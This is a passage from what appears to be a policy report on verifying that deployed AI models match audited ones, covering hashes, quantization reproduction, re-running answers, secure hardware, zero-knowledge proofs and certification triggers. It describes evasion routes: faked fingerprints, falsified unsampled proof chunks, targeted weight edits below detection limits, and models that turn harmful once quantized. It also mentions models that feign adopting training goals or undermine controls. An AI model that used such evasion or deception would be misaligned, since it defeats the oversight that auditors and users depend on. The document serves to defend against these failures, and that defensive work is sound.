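A hash doesn't show who published it, so the provider can add a digital signature, a number computed from the hash and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed that hash, but not that the model is good or that the provider is running it.

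Developers have begun to sign their models in this way. But as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, people who run models on their own computers usually run a quantized version, often made by someone other than the developer. Neither its hash nor the hash of its standard form matches the original's. Whoever converted the model can sign the new file, but the signature would be valid even if that person were dishonest. To confirm that the file is a faithful conversion, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

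### Why honest conversions differ

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion from the original weights. Those weights and the calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but no publisher recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion program. GGUF has no field for this information, so the result is due to the format as much as to the publishers' habits. The criterion was also strict, since someone willing to guess the environment could have reproduced at least three of the files.

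The environment matters because it affects rounding. A typical 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks and stores one scale per block and a small whole number per weight. Each weight is roughly its number times the scale. The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. If two scales are almost equally good, this difference can determine which one the program keeps, and that can change the stored numbers. For example, a weight of 0.27 is stored as 5 with a scale of 0.05, but as 6 with a scale of 0.048.

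Liu and Tsai converted the same weights on two kinds of computer and got different files in three of four formats. When they turned off the one-step calculation with a single compiler setting, the files matched exactly in all four. The setting made no measurable difference to quality in the one model they tested for it. The setting is not the default in llama.cpp, which most of these publishers use.

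They also tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published descriptions, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. Once they supplied the arithmetic setting and the exact format of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on one type of processor. They could not recompute the calibration data, even from the same text, and using their own version changed 141 of the 335 tables of weights in one model. A publisher who wants others to check a conversion therefore has to supply the calibration file.

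### How much difference to allow

If exact reproduction fails, a certifier could accept differences no larger than those between honest conversions. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, measuring each weight's change relative to the standard deviation of the weights in its table. In one comparison of honest conversions, 0.22% of the weights changed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Deliberate alterations typically moved a weight about 20 times as far.

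They therefore counted only the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Across five pairs of build environments, honest conversions differed in at most 0.19% of the weights by this measure, so they set the limit at that level. The test flagged every model in which they had altered at least 0.2% of the weights at random. Just under that level, about two million altered weights could pass as honest variation. A verifier who knows which two environments are involved can use a tighter limit. With that limit, the test could reliably detect alterations as small as 0.02% to 0.1% of the weights in a table, depending on the pair.

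These figures apply to alterations spread at random. Liu and Tsai also showed that someone who chooses which weights to alter can change a model's answers while staying below every limit they tried. Counting altered weights is therefore no better a way to judge risk than counting altered replies. Liu and Tsai recommend exact reproduction instead, because altering even one weight then changes the hash.

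Exactly reproducing a model's quantization does not show that the quantized model is safe, because someone can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well but becomes harmful when correctly quantized. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing and hashing the quantized file that users will run.

### Re-running answers with a trusted copy

A provider can store a file with the right hash and still answer users with a different model. An auditor who has a trusted copy of the weights can re-run a request and compare the answers, but they rarely match exactly even when the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling turned off, and none of the outputs exactly matched those from their own copy.

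The rounding differences that Cooper and colleagues describe between chips can also arise on a single machine. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times without random sampling, produced 80 different outputs.

Software alone can have the same effect. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) changed only the GPU routine that multiplies matrices in a quantized model, and all 64 answers in the largest test changed. When Chen restarted the system and repeated smaller runs, each routine reproduced its own answers exactly. The routines computed the same whole-number sums and differed only in how they scaled and rounded the results. Two honest providers using the same weights and chips could therefore consistently produce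 different text.

Token-DiFR, one of the two methods in the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, allows for this by scoring each token separately:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a random seed, so that both generate the same random numbers.
2. At each position, the provider's model gives every possible next token a raw score. The provider adds a random number to each score, multiplied by the temperature, and outputs the token with the highest total.
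3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into the trusted copy and calculates the same totals for every position.
4. The auditor subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. If both sides chose the same token, the result is zero.
5. The auditor caps extreme values, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

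Suppose the auditor's totals for three tokens are 2.40, 2.39 and 0.60. If the provider returned the second token, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it returned the third, the gap is 1.80, which points to a different model or setting. An early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons, because the auditor continues from the provider's text. The check is faster than generating the answer again, since the trusted copy can process all the tokens at once.

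With the seed fixed, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, usually between 1,000 and 5,000 when the provider stored the model's key-value cache in 8 bits instead of 16.

The result also depends on which runs the auditor accepts as honest. For the largest of the three models, Karvonen and colleagues found that one standard software library differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit memory did. Including it in the honest baseline would have made the test less sensitive. They left it out, so the test would flag an honest provider who used that library. Even without it, the basic score could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the baseline covered several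 hardware set-ups.

The paper's other method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider records the model's internal activity, thousands of numbers per token, and compresses it to a short fingerprint with an agreed random matrix. The auditor does the same with the trusted copy and measures the distance between the fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999.

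However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the audited model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write an answer with another model and then run the audited model over it. This wouldn't save any computation, so the method should deter a provider who wants to cut costs, but not one who wants to give users answers that the audited model would refuse to give.

Both methods require the weights, so they suit open models, a developer's internal checks, or an auditor whom the developer trusts with a copy. Token-DiFR also needs the seed unless the auditor requests answers at temperature zero, but a provider could treat those requests differently. If the seeds are on record, the auditor can check a random sample of answers that users have already received. The provider can't tell in advance which answers the auditor will check, which is an advantage over the statistical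 tests that outsiders run without help.

Re-running can also reveal faults outside the weights, which a hash of the weights would not detect. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its serving software had degraded answers for weeks by preventing the model from choosing the most likely tokens.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A provider that won't share its weights with an auditor can have a chip check them instead, using a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs there. When the software starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

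Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use this in *Attestable Audits* to link an audit to later answers:

1. The provider sends its encrypted model to a protected environment, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The environment hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the hashes to the result. A public log stores the statement.
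3. To serve users, the provider loads the model into another protected environment. The software there compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ.
4. Each user receives a signed statement with every answer, linking the weights, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

The provider can also quantize the model inside a protected environment, which then signs a statement that the quantized file came from the original. For anyone who trusts the hardware, the signed statement restores the link between the two files that quantization breaks, so no second computer has to reproduce the quantized file.

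Signing every result separately can be slow. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to show that a model was run on a standard test, measured about one second per attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reduces the work by hashing the weights once, at start-up, and combining the hashes of several results so that one signature covers them all.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model on ordinary processors at about two tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. They put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure seems to be for unprotected processors. By their own prices, the protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a factor of about 48.

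Newer GPUs support protected environments directly, and the slowdown from using them has fallen sharply. Cai and colleagues measured throughput losses of under 3% on an Nvidia H100 with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with only one. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed that the environment was secure.

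The main uncertainty is how secure the hardware is. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a trend towards hardware that gives up resistance to physical attack for speed. This may be acceptable when a company rents machines from an independent cloud operator and wants to protect its data. It is a more serious weakness in an audit if the provider under suspicion owns the data centre, because it then has physical access to the chips.

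An auditor must also inspect the software that the hardware hashed, because a chip will sign a program's hash even if the program checks the audited model and then loads a different one. Schnabl and colleagues therefore want the code to be public, so that anyone can rebuild it and confirm that its hash matches.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the provider proves that it knows weights w that match the published commitment, and that the agreed network with those weights turns input x into output y. The provider rewrites the network as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with lookup tables for steps such as ReLU, and produces a proof that the auditor can check without repeating the calculation.

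*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that must show its credit scores come from an approved model. The auditor receives a proof, a commitment to the model and a commitment to the approved inputs, but never sees the model. The same technique can cover an audit itself. The paper describes an earlier system, ZKAudit, that can prove facts about a model's training and data, for a copyright check, for example, while keeping both secret.

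Proofs take far longer than the calculations they cover. For a model with 110 weights, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to prove a result that takes about five microseconds to compute, which is more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. Proving an output from an image classifier with 3.5 million weights took about eight seconds. A delay of that length would be practical for a disputed credit decision, but large language models have tens of thousands of times as many weights as that classifier.

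In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduced the work for Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, by proving only part of the calculation. They divided the calculation into 163 chunks, committed to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next, and then proved the first and last chunks and three others chosen at random.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Registering the model, once per version | 5.4 hours |
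| Calculating the answer in whole-number arithmetic | 13.5 hours |
| Committing to all the chunks and proving five | 21 minutes |
| Verifying the proof, without the weights | 46 seconds |

Each further answer would thus take about 13.9 hours. The figures come from a single run that allowed at most eight tokens for the prompt and answer together. Nearly all of that time went on the slow whole-number calculation, so better software might shorten it considerably. Proving time may also grow slowly with text length. In a smaller model, doubling the limit from eight to sixteen tokens raised it only from 95 to 99 seconds.

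The prototype's proofs may leak information about the weights, so it is not a zero-knowledge system. It also uses test parameters, and whoever generated them might be able to forge a proof. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to deploy the method.

### What a sample of layers leaves unproved

Lim and Yong proved three of the 161 chunks. The proof for the first chunk ties the calculation to the prompt, and the proof for the last ties it to the answer. For the other 158, the provider has committed to each chunk's inputs and outputs but has not proved that the model's weights turn one into the other. A provider could therefore invent the numbers partway through, calculate correctly from there, and still obtain a valid proof for the last chunk.

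If one middle chunk is false, an audit has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of selecting it. Catching it with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. If half the chunks were false, a single audit would catch at least one about 88% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a provider who skips a large part of the calculation than one who falsifies a single step. The random choice must come from outside, after the provider has committed, because a provider who could predict it would falsify only chunks that the auditor won't check.

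The auditor can ask for proofs of every chunk. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving all 47 chunks took about 21 minutes, while proving seven took under five. Lim and Yong did not attempt this with the 70-billion-weight model.

Even a complete proof would cover only the whole-number version of the model. In the smaller model, this version and the original gave the same next token the highest probability at about 85% of positions. Nobody has measured this agreement for the larger model. An auditor who tested the original and later received proofs about the whole-number version would have evidence about two noticeably different models. The auditor would need to test the whole-number version, and the provider would need to serve it to users.

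### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Extra cost | Who sees the weights | Legitimate changes it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | That the provider runs the file it hashed | Negligible | Anyone who checks the file | None |
| Repeating the quantization | The original weights and calibration data | One conversion per file | Whoever repeats it | The recorded conversion |
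| Re-running answers | The auditor's own copy and the record of answers and seeds | One pass through the model per checked answer | The auditor | Differences in hardware and software within the honest baseline |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and the attested software | About 1% to 3% on recent, well-configured GPUs | Nobody outside the provider, if the hardware is secure | Conversions made and signed inside the hardware |
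| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and its set-up | A factor of 100,000 for tiny models; impractical for large ones | Nobody outside the provider | None without a new commitment |

For a large language model with secret weights, secure hardware is the only one of these methods that could cover every answer with reasonable overhead. If the developer will trust an auditor with the weights, the auditor can re-run a random sample of answers, which avoids relying on the chip maker. Zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to small models that make important individual decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise recommend them for audits on demand, where an auditor may want to check a single result months later.

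All these methods establish a model's identity, but not its safety. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the protected model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases on one benchmark, and the attestation would have been equally valid at 50%. If an audited chatbot is tricked into explaining how to make a nerve agent, its provider can still prove that the audited weights produced the explanation. Unless the commitment also covers the hidden instructions and safety filters, the provider can change them and still prove that the same weights ran.

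The evidence also covers only the computations that the provider submits, so a provider could keep proving results for the audited model while serving the public a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. Attaching an attestation to every answer narrows the gap, because users can notice when an answer lacks one. But if a company attests the answers it sells to businesses and not those in its free app, the app's users can't tell whether they are talking to the same model.

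## Fitting the comparisons into an audit and certification regime

Proof that the audited weights produced an answer helps a regulator only if someone has recorded what the audit covered and decided what should happen when the model changes. The example of a hypothetical pharmacy chain shows how a regime could do both. The chain's assistant, built on a language model, decides which customer messages need a pharmacist and answers the rest itself. Its certificate states that it misclassifies at most 5% of messages and refuses at least 98% of requests for help obtaining prescription drugs illegally. In the January audit, it misclassified 3% of messages and refused 99% of such requests.

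### From registration to re-audit

1. The company and the auditor register the reference model. They record hashes of the weights in the precision that customers will get, along with the system prompt, filters, tools and software settings, and they keep a copy that still runs.
2. The certificate states what counts as the same model. Here, that could mean identical weights on any approved server or, failing that, behaviour within set limits on the two certified properties.
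3. The auditor sets tolerances by measuring how much the reference model's behaviour varies when nothing important has changed.
4. The company logs every change, and the auditor monitors the service.
5. Rules agreed in advance determine whether a change calls for disclosure, a partial re-test or a new audit.

Suppose the reference model's sorting decisions differ on up to 0.3% of messages between approved servers. A tolerance for disagreement below 0.3% could then flag a model that had only moved from one approved server to another. The tolerance also can't exceed 2%, because the reference model's error rate is 3% and the certificate caps errors at 5%. If the reference model's error rate were 4.8%, the upper limit would be 0.2%, so no tolerance would work and the auditor would have to measure errors directly after every change.

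For the last step, the regime can use the three triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose.

| Trigger | Example for the pharmacy assistant | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals change significantly, or a dangerous ability appears | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Replies to a large set of fixed prompts shift in content or format | Updated documentation |
| Component | The company changes the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the computation allowed per answer | Log entry within a fixed period |

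The capability and drift triggers depend on test results, so neither can take effect until someone runs the tests. The company knows about a new component before release, so the process would naturally start with the log entry. The proposal also has no step between updating documents and a full re-evaluation. A regime could add one by requiring the auditor to repeat the tests for any certified property that a logged change might affect, with a new audit if a test fails.

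### Four changes to one model

In March the company moves the assistant to new chips, and the hash of the weights still matches. The auditor re-runs a random sample of recorded answers on its own copy, as in Token-DiFR, and finds differences no larger than those between approved servers. This is good evidence that the audited weights are running. Faulty serving software can still spoil the answers, so the auditor also sends 5,000 recent messages through the old and new servers. The sorting decisions differ on 0.2% of them, which is within the tolerance, so the change needs only a log entry. If the new chips had produced larger differences, the auditor would have needed a trusted machine with the same chips to check whether rounding caused them.

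In May the company quantizes the model to 4 bits, which changes both the file's hash and the hash of its standard form. If the company kept the conversion settings, the auditor can repeat the conversion and confirm that the new file came from the reference model, but this doesn't show how the new model behaves. On 5,000 recent messages, the two models sort 60 (1.2%) differently. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1.5%, so if the reference model still errs on 3% of current messages, the quantized model errs on at most about 4.5%. The auditor can establish this without having a pharmacist judge any of the messages. Ordinary messages include few illegal requests, so the auditor must also repeat the refusal test. The quantized model refuses 988 of 1,000 such requests and the reference model 990.

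In July the company fine-tunes the model to refuse more illegal requests. The auditor can match neurons to confirm that the new model descends from the old one, and use model diffing to look for side effects worth testing. Refusals rise to 998 of 1,000. However, the new model disagrees with the reference model on 200 of 5,000 sorting decisions, or 4%, so its error rate could be as high as 7%. Pharmacists therefore judge those 200 messages. Because there are only two categories, exactly one model is right on each message. The new model is right on 90 and wrong on 110, a net increase of 20 errors, or 0.4 percentage points. This puts its error rate at about 3.4%, safely below the cap.

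The auditor still has to test harmless questions about doses, because a model trained to refuse more may refuse those too. Under the capability trigger, a significant change in refusals would require a full re-evaluation even when refusals improve. That could discourage companies from fixing safety problems, so a partial re-test that covers likely side effects seems better here.

In September the company writes a new system prompt that asks the assistant to be more helpful and to send fewer customers to a pharmacist. Comparisons of the weights show no change, so an attestation that covers only the weights remains valid. The component trigger applies, however, and the auditor runs the same weights with the old and new prompts. Refusals fall to 960 of 1,000, below the certified 98%, and the company must withdraw the prompt or lose the certificate. If the company had not logged the prompt, the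 auditor could have noticed the change only through a monitor on the interface.

### How small changes add up

Suppose the auditor compared each version only with the one before it and allowed the error rate to rise by up to one percentage point each time. A model whose error rate rose from 3.0% to 3.7%, then 4.4%, then 5.1% would pass all three comparisons, although the last rate is above the cap. The auditor therefore has to compare every version with the reference model. Comparing it with the previous version still helps identify which update raised the error rate.

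Comparison with the reference model can also miss errors. If customers start asking about a new drug, both models may sort the same messages wrongly, and the auditor will see no disagreement. The periodic reassessment that CERRE suggests for accumulated changes could also catch this, provided the auditor has a fresh random sample labelled and measures the error rate directly. CERRE adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra burden on companies. After a full audit, the latest version can become the new reference model. The 5% cap must stay fixed, because a cap defined relative to the newest reference model would allow the same decline again after every audit.

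### Labelling only the disagreements

In the July example, pharmacists judged 200 messages instead of 5,000. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this idea into a statistical procedure for deciding whether to release an update. Let Δ be the new model's error rate minus the old one's, and let ρ be the share of cases on which the two disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases add nothing to Δ. It follows that Δ can't exceed ρ. The company chooses a tolerance ε and proceeds as follows:

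1. Run both models on live traffic and record whether they agree. This requires no labels.
2. Keep a running upper limit on ρ. If it falls below ε, certify the update.
3. Otherwise, pick disagreements at random and have people label them. Weight each labelled case by one divided by its chance of being picked, so that the sample represents all the disagreements.
4. Keep a running interval for Δ. Certify the update once the whole interval is below ε, and raise an alarm once the whole interval is above zero.

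With an error budget of 5%, the chance that the procedure ever gives a false verdict is at most 5%, even if the company checks the results continuously and stops as soon as it likes the answer. An ordinary test with a fixed sample size loses its guarantee under those conditions. The company can also let another AI model choose which disagreements to label. Bad choices waste labels but don't invalidate the verdict, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being chosen.

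Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the procedure needs about ρ²/ε² labels, while labelling traffic without regard to disagreement needs about ρ/ε². If the models disagree on 4% of cases (ρ = 0.04), the procedure in theory needs 1/25 as many labels. Balachandran proves that no other procedure with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better.

The measured savings were smaller but still large. Balachandran tested 715 pairs of classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. At a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of 1,672 checks on acceptable updates needed no labels at all. The 163 checks with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for uniform labelling, a seven- to ninefold reduction. In the main experiment, the procedure raised an alarm in 651 of 660 runs where the update had increased the error rate by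 at least two points, and in none of the 2,406 runs where the update had done no harm.

The 56% figure depends heavily on the kinds of update in the experiment. Most of them changed only a small classifier on top of a fixed network, and seven of the eleven types were harmless by design. Quantizing such a classifier to 4 bits barely changed its answers, but that is weak evidence about quantizing an entire language model. Another method of compressing the classifier, which an engineer might also have assumed was safe, typically raised the error rate by 14 points.

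The guarantee also depends on three assumptions. The loss from an answer must depend only on the answer and the correct label, which fits the pharmacy assistant's sorting decisions but not its written replies. The choice of cases to label must not depend on how they turned out, so a company that labels messages because customers complained about them would bias the result. The traffic must also stay stable. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of change, the interval missed the moving average it was meant to track in about 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to 6.5% of these shorter periods.

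An average can also hide rare but serious failures. The company can run the procedure separately for particular groups of messages, but illegal requests may be too rare in live traffic for this to work. The auditor therefore still needs a dedicated test of whether the model refuses them.

One error budget can cover an unlimited series of updates if the updates' shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds the budget. With a total of 5%, the first update could get about 3.04%, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on. The tenth update gets 0.03%, but it needs only about twice as many labels as the first, because the number of labels grows logarithmically as the share shrinks.

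Balachandran writes that this rules out creeping decline "in the family-wise sense", meaning that the series probably contains no false verdicts. The losses permitted by correct verdicts can still add up, so the auditor should also run the same procedure with the reference model in place of the previous version. This requires more labels, because disagreement with the reference model tends to grow with each update. The company also has to keep the reference model running on live traffic.

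### Access and trade secrets

An outside auditor can run most of these comparisons only with the company's help. In 2026, several leading developers gave outsiders much more access than before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

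Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but readers can't judge that material for themselves.

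In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

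Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Some of this work compares model versions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with earlier versions from its own development. Apollo's new pilot will follow models through training, evaluation and internal use, but its four stated questions all concern whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone could detect this. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests. Neither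 project includes checking whether customers later receive the model that the assessors examined. METR's broader access at Anthropic might allow such a check but doesn't oblige anyone to do it.

Future agreements could easily fill this gap by giving assessors the hash of each model they examine and the right to check it against the model on the company's servers after release. Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle here than in a full risk assessment, because a public statement that two hashes match, or that refusals fell by one point, reveals almost nothing useful to a competitor. The auditor can see the sensitive material and publish only the result, or secure hardware can run the comparison without showing the weights to anyone.

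The secrecy problem is harder when one company modifies another's system. CERRE wants guidance on how the original provider's duty to help the new provider fits with the protection of trade secrets.

### Keeping the reference model

An auditor can't compare a new version with a reference model that no longer runs. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but doesn't require them to keep the model itself available. In a sample of 22 models that three providers had retired, the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months. A provider may still have the weights after retiring a model from a service, but outsiders can no longer test the model there.

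A successor can't stand in for a lost reference model. Ku and Siddiqui compared models' answers to 50 approve-or-decline cases. When they switched from Llama 3.3 70B to the replacement recommended by the host, Groq, 19 decisions changed, 18 of them from approve to decline. The settings for the two models also differed, so the replacement may not explain all 19 changes. Random variation probably explains little, because repeated runs of the same model rarely changed a decision.

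The best available answer is to deposit an encrypted copy of the model with the auditor or an independent custodian, together with the software, prompts and settings needed to run it. Storage is cheap, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Keeping the model runnable as chips and software change is harder, and each extra copy is a target for theft. Splitting the decryption key between the provider and the custodian would reduce that risk.

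The deposit should last as long as any version that relies on the certificate is in use, plus a period for disputes. The ten-year rule for documents is a reasonable starting point. If a provider refuses to deposit the weights, the auditor can at least save a large set of answers and log probabilities for later comparisons on the same prompts, though not on new ones.

### Permission, cost and competence

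Terms of service can stop outsiders from testing a model. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the company's concerns. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers, who might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period to qualify. A simpler solution for certified models is for the certifier to refuse a certificate to any company that forbids independent tests.

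The regime can limit costs by running cheap checks on every update and reserving expensive ones for changes that need them. Human judgement usually costs much more than hashing or monitoring log probabilities, so Balachandran's savings matter, but the procedure requires running two models on the same traffic. The extra computation is modest for a small classifier but could be substantial for a large language model with millions of users, so the auditor might run the old model on only a sample of requests.

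Auditors need skill as well as access to the models. Anthropic expects evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have adopted its training goals. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A certifier could check competence by giving each auditor a set of models, some unchanged and some secretly quantized, fine-tuned or given a new prompt. An auditor who missed the changes or flagged the unchanged models would not be ready to certify deployed models.

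### Behaviour set outside the weights

Prompts, filters and tools can change an assistant's behaviour as much as retraining can. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a model can gain abilities when it generates many attempts at an answer, reasons for longer or works inside software that gives it memory and tools. A company could therefore make a system more capable by doubling the computation allowed per answer, without changing the weights. The legal thresholds that Ansari reviews cover only the computation used in training.

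A certificate should therefore cover the whole configuration. CERRE suggests classifying changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards or the organisation that runs it. The first three can go into a log with a hash for each component, and the auditor can test the complete system as customers use it. Organisational changes need other evidence. If the pharmacy chain halves the number of pharmacists who read the messages passed on to them, customers may be less safe even though the assistant's answers stay the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks at AI developers depend on procedures and controls as much as on the model.

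Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. But these methods are ready to use only if the company cooperates. A company that lies about which model it serves could also keep a false log, so the auditor needs to check some entries against attested servers or recorded answers.

### Who should set the thresholds

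Lawmakers and public authorities have the strongest claim to decide how much harm is acceptable, and their limits apply equally to every company. But they act slowly, and a numerical limit written into law can outlast the technology it was meant for. CERRE sees a use for numerical thresholds where feasible, because they make outcomes predictable for companies, but it warns against rigid criteria. It would combine thresholds with general principles and lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial. EU guidance on medical software already uses worked examples and a flowchart.

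Standards bodies have more technical expertise, but they can also be slow, as the delays to the AI Act's standards show. An auditor can fit the tolerance to each model, though companies might then choose the most lenient auditor. Providers know their own models best, but they also have the most to gain from a loose tolerance. California nevertheless lets large developers choose their own criterion.

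Many public evaluators also lack the power to enforce any threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions identified were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. An auditor's threshold would matter there mainly if customers or public buyers required a certificate.

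Much of the dispute goes away if each body decides only what it is suited to decide. For the pharmacy assistant, a public authority would set the 5% and 98% limits, because they determine how much risk customers bear. A standards body would specify the test method, the sample size and the acceptable rate of false alarms. The auditor would measure the 0.3% variation between servers. The company could propose tolerances and planned changes, but someone else would approve them.

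Any published threshold gives companies a reason to aim for the threshold itself. For example, a company can split a large update into several small ones that each stay below the threshold, although comparing the updated model with the reference model would expose this.

A company that knows the test requests can also train the assistant to refuse exactly those, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private. The certifier can publish the limit and the method but draw the test requests after the company has committed to a version, partly from recent traffic that didn't exist during training. Secret tests make a bad result harder for a company to contest, so the auditor should release the requests once it has retired them. The company can then run them on the deposited copy of the version that failed and check the auditor's count.
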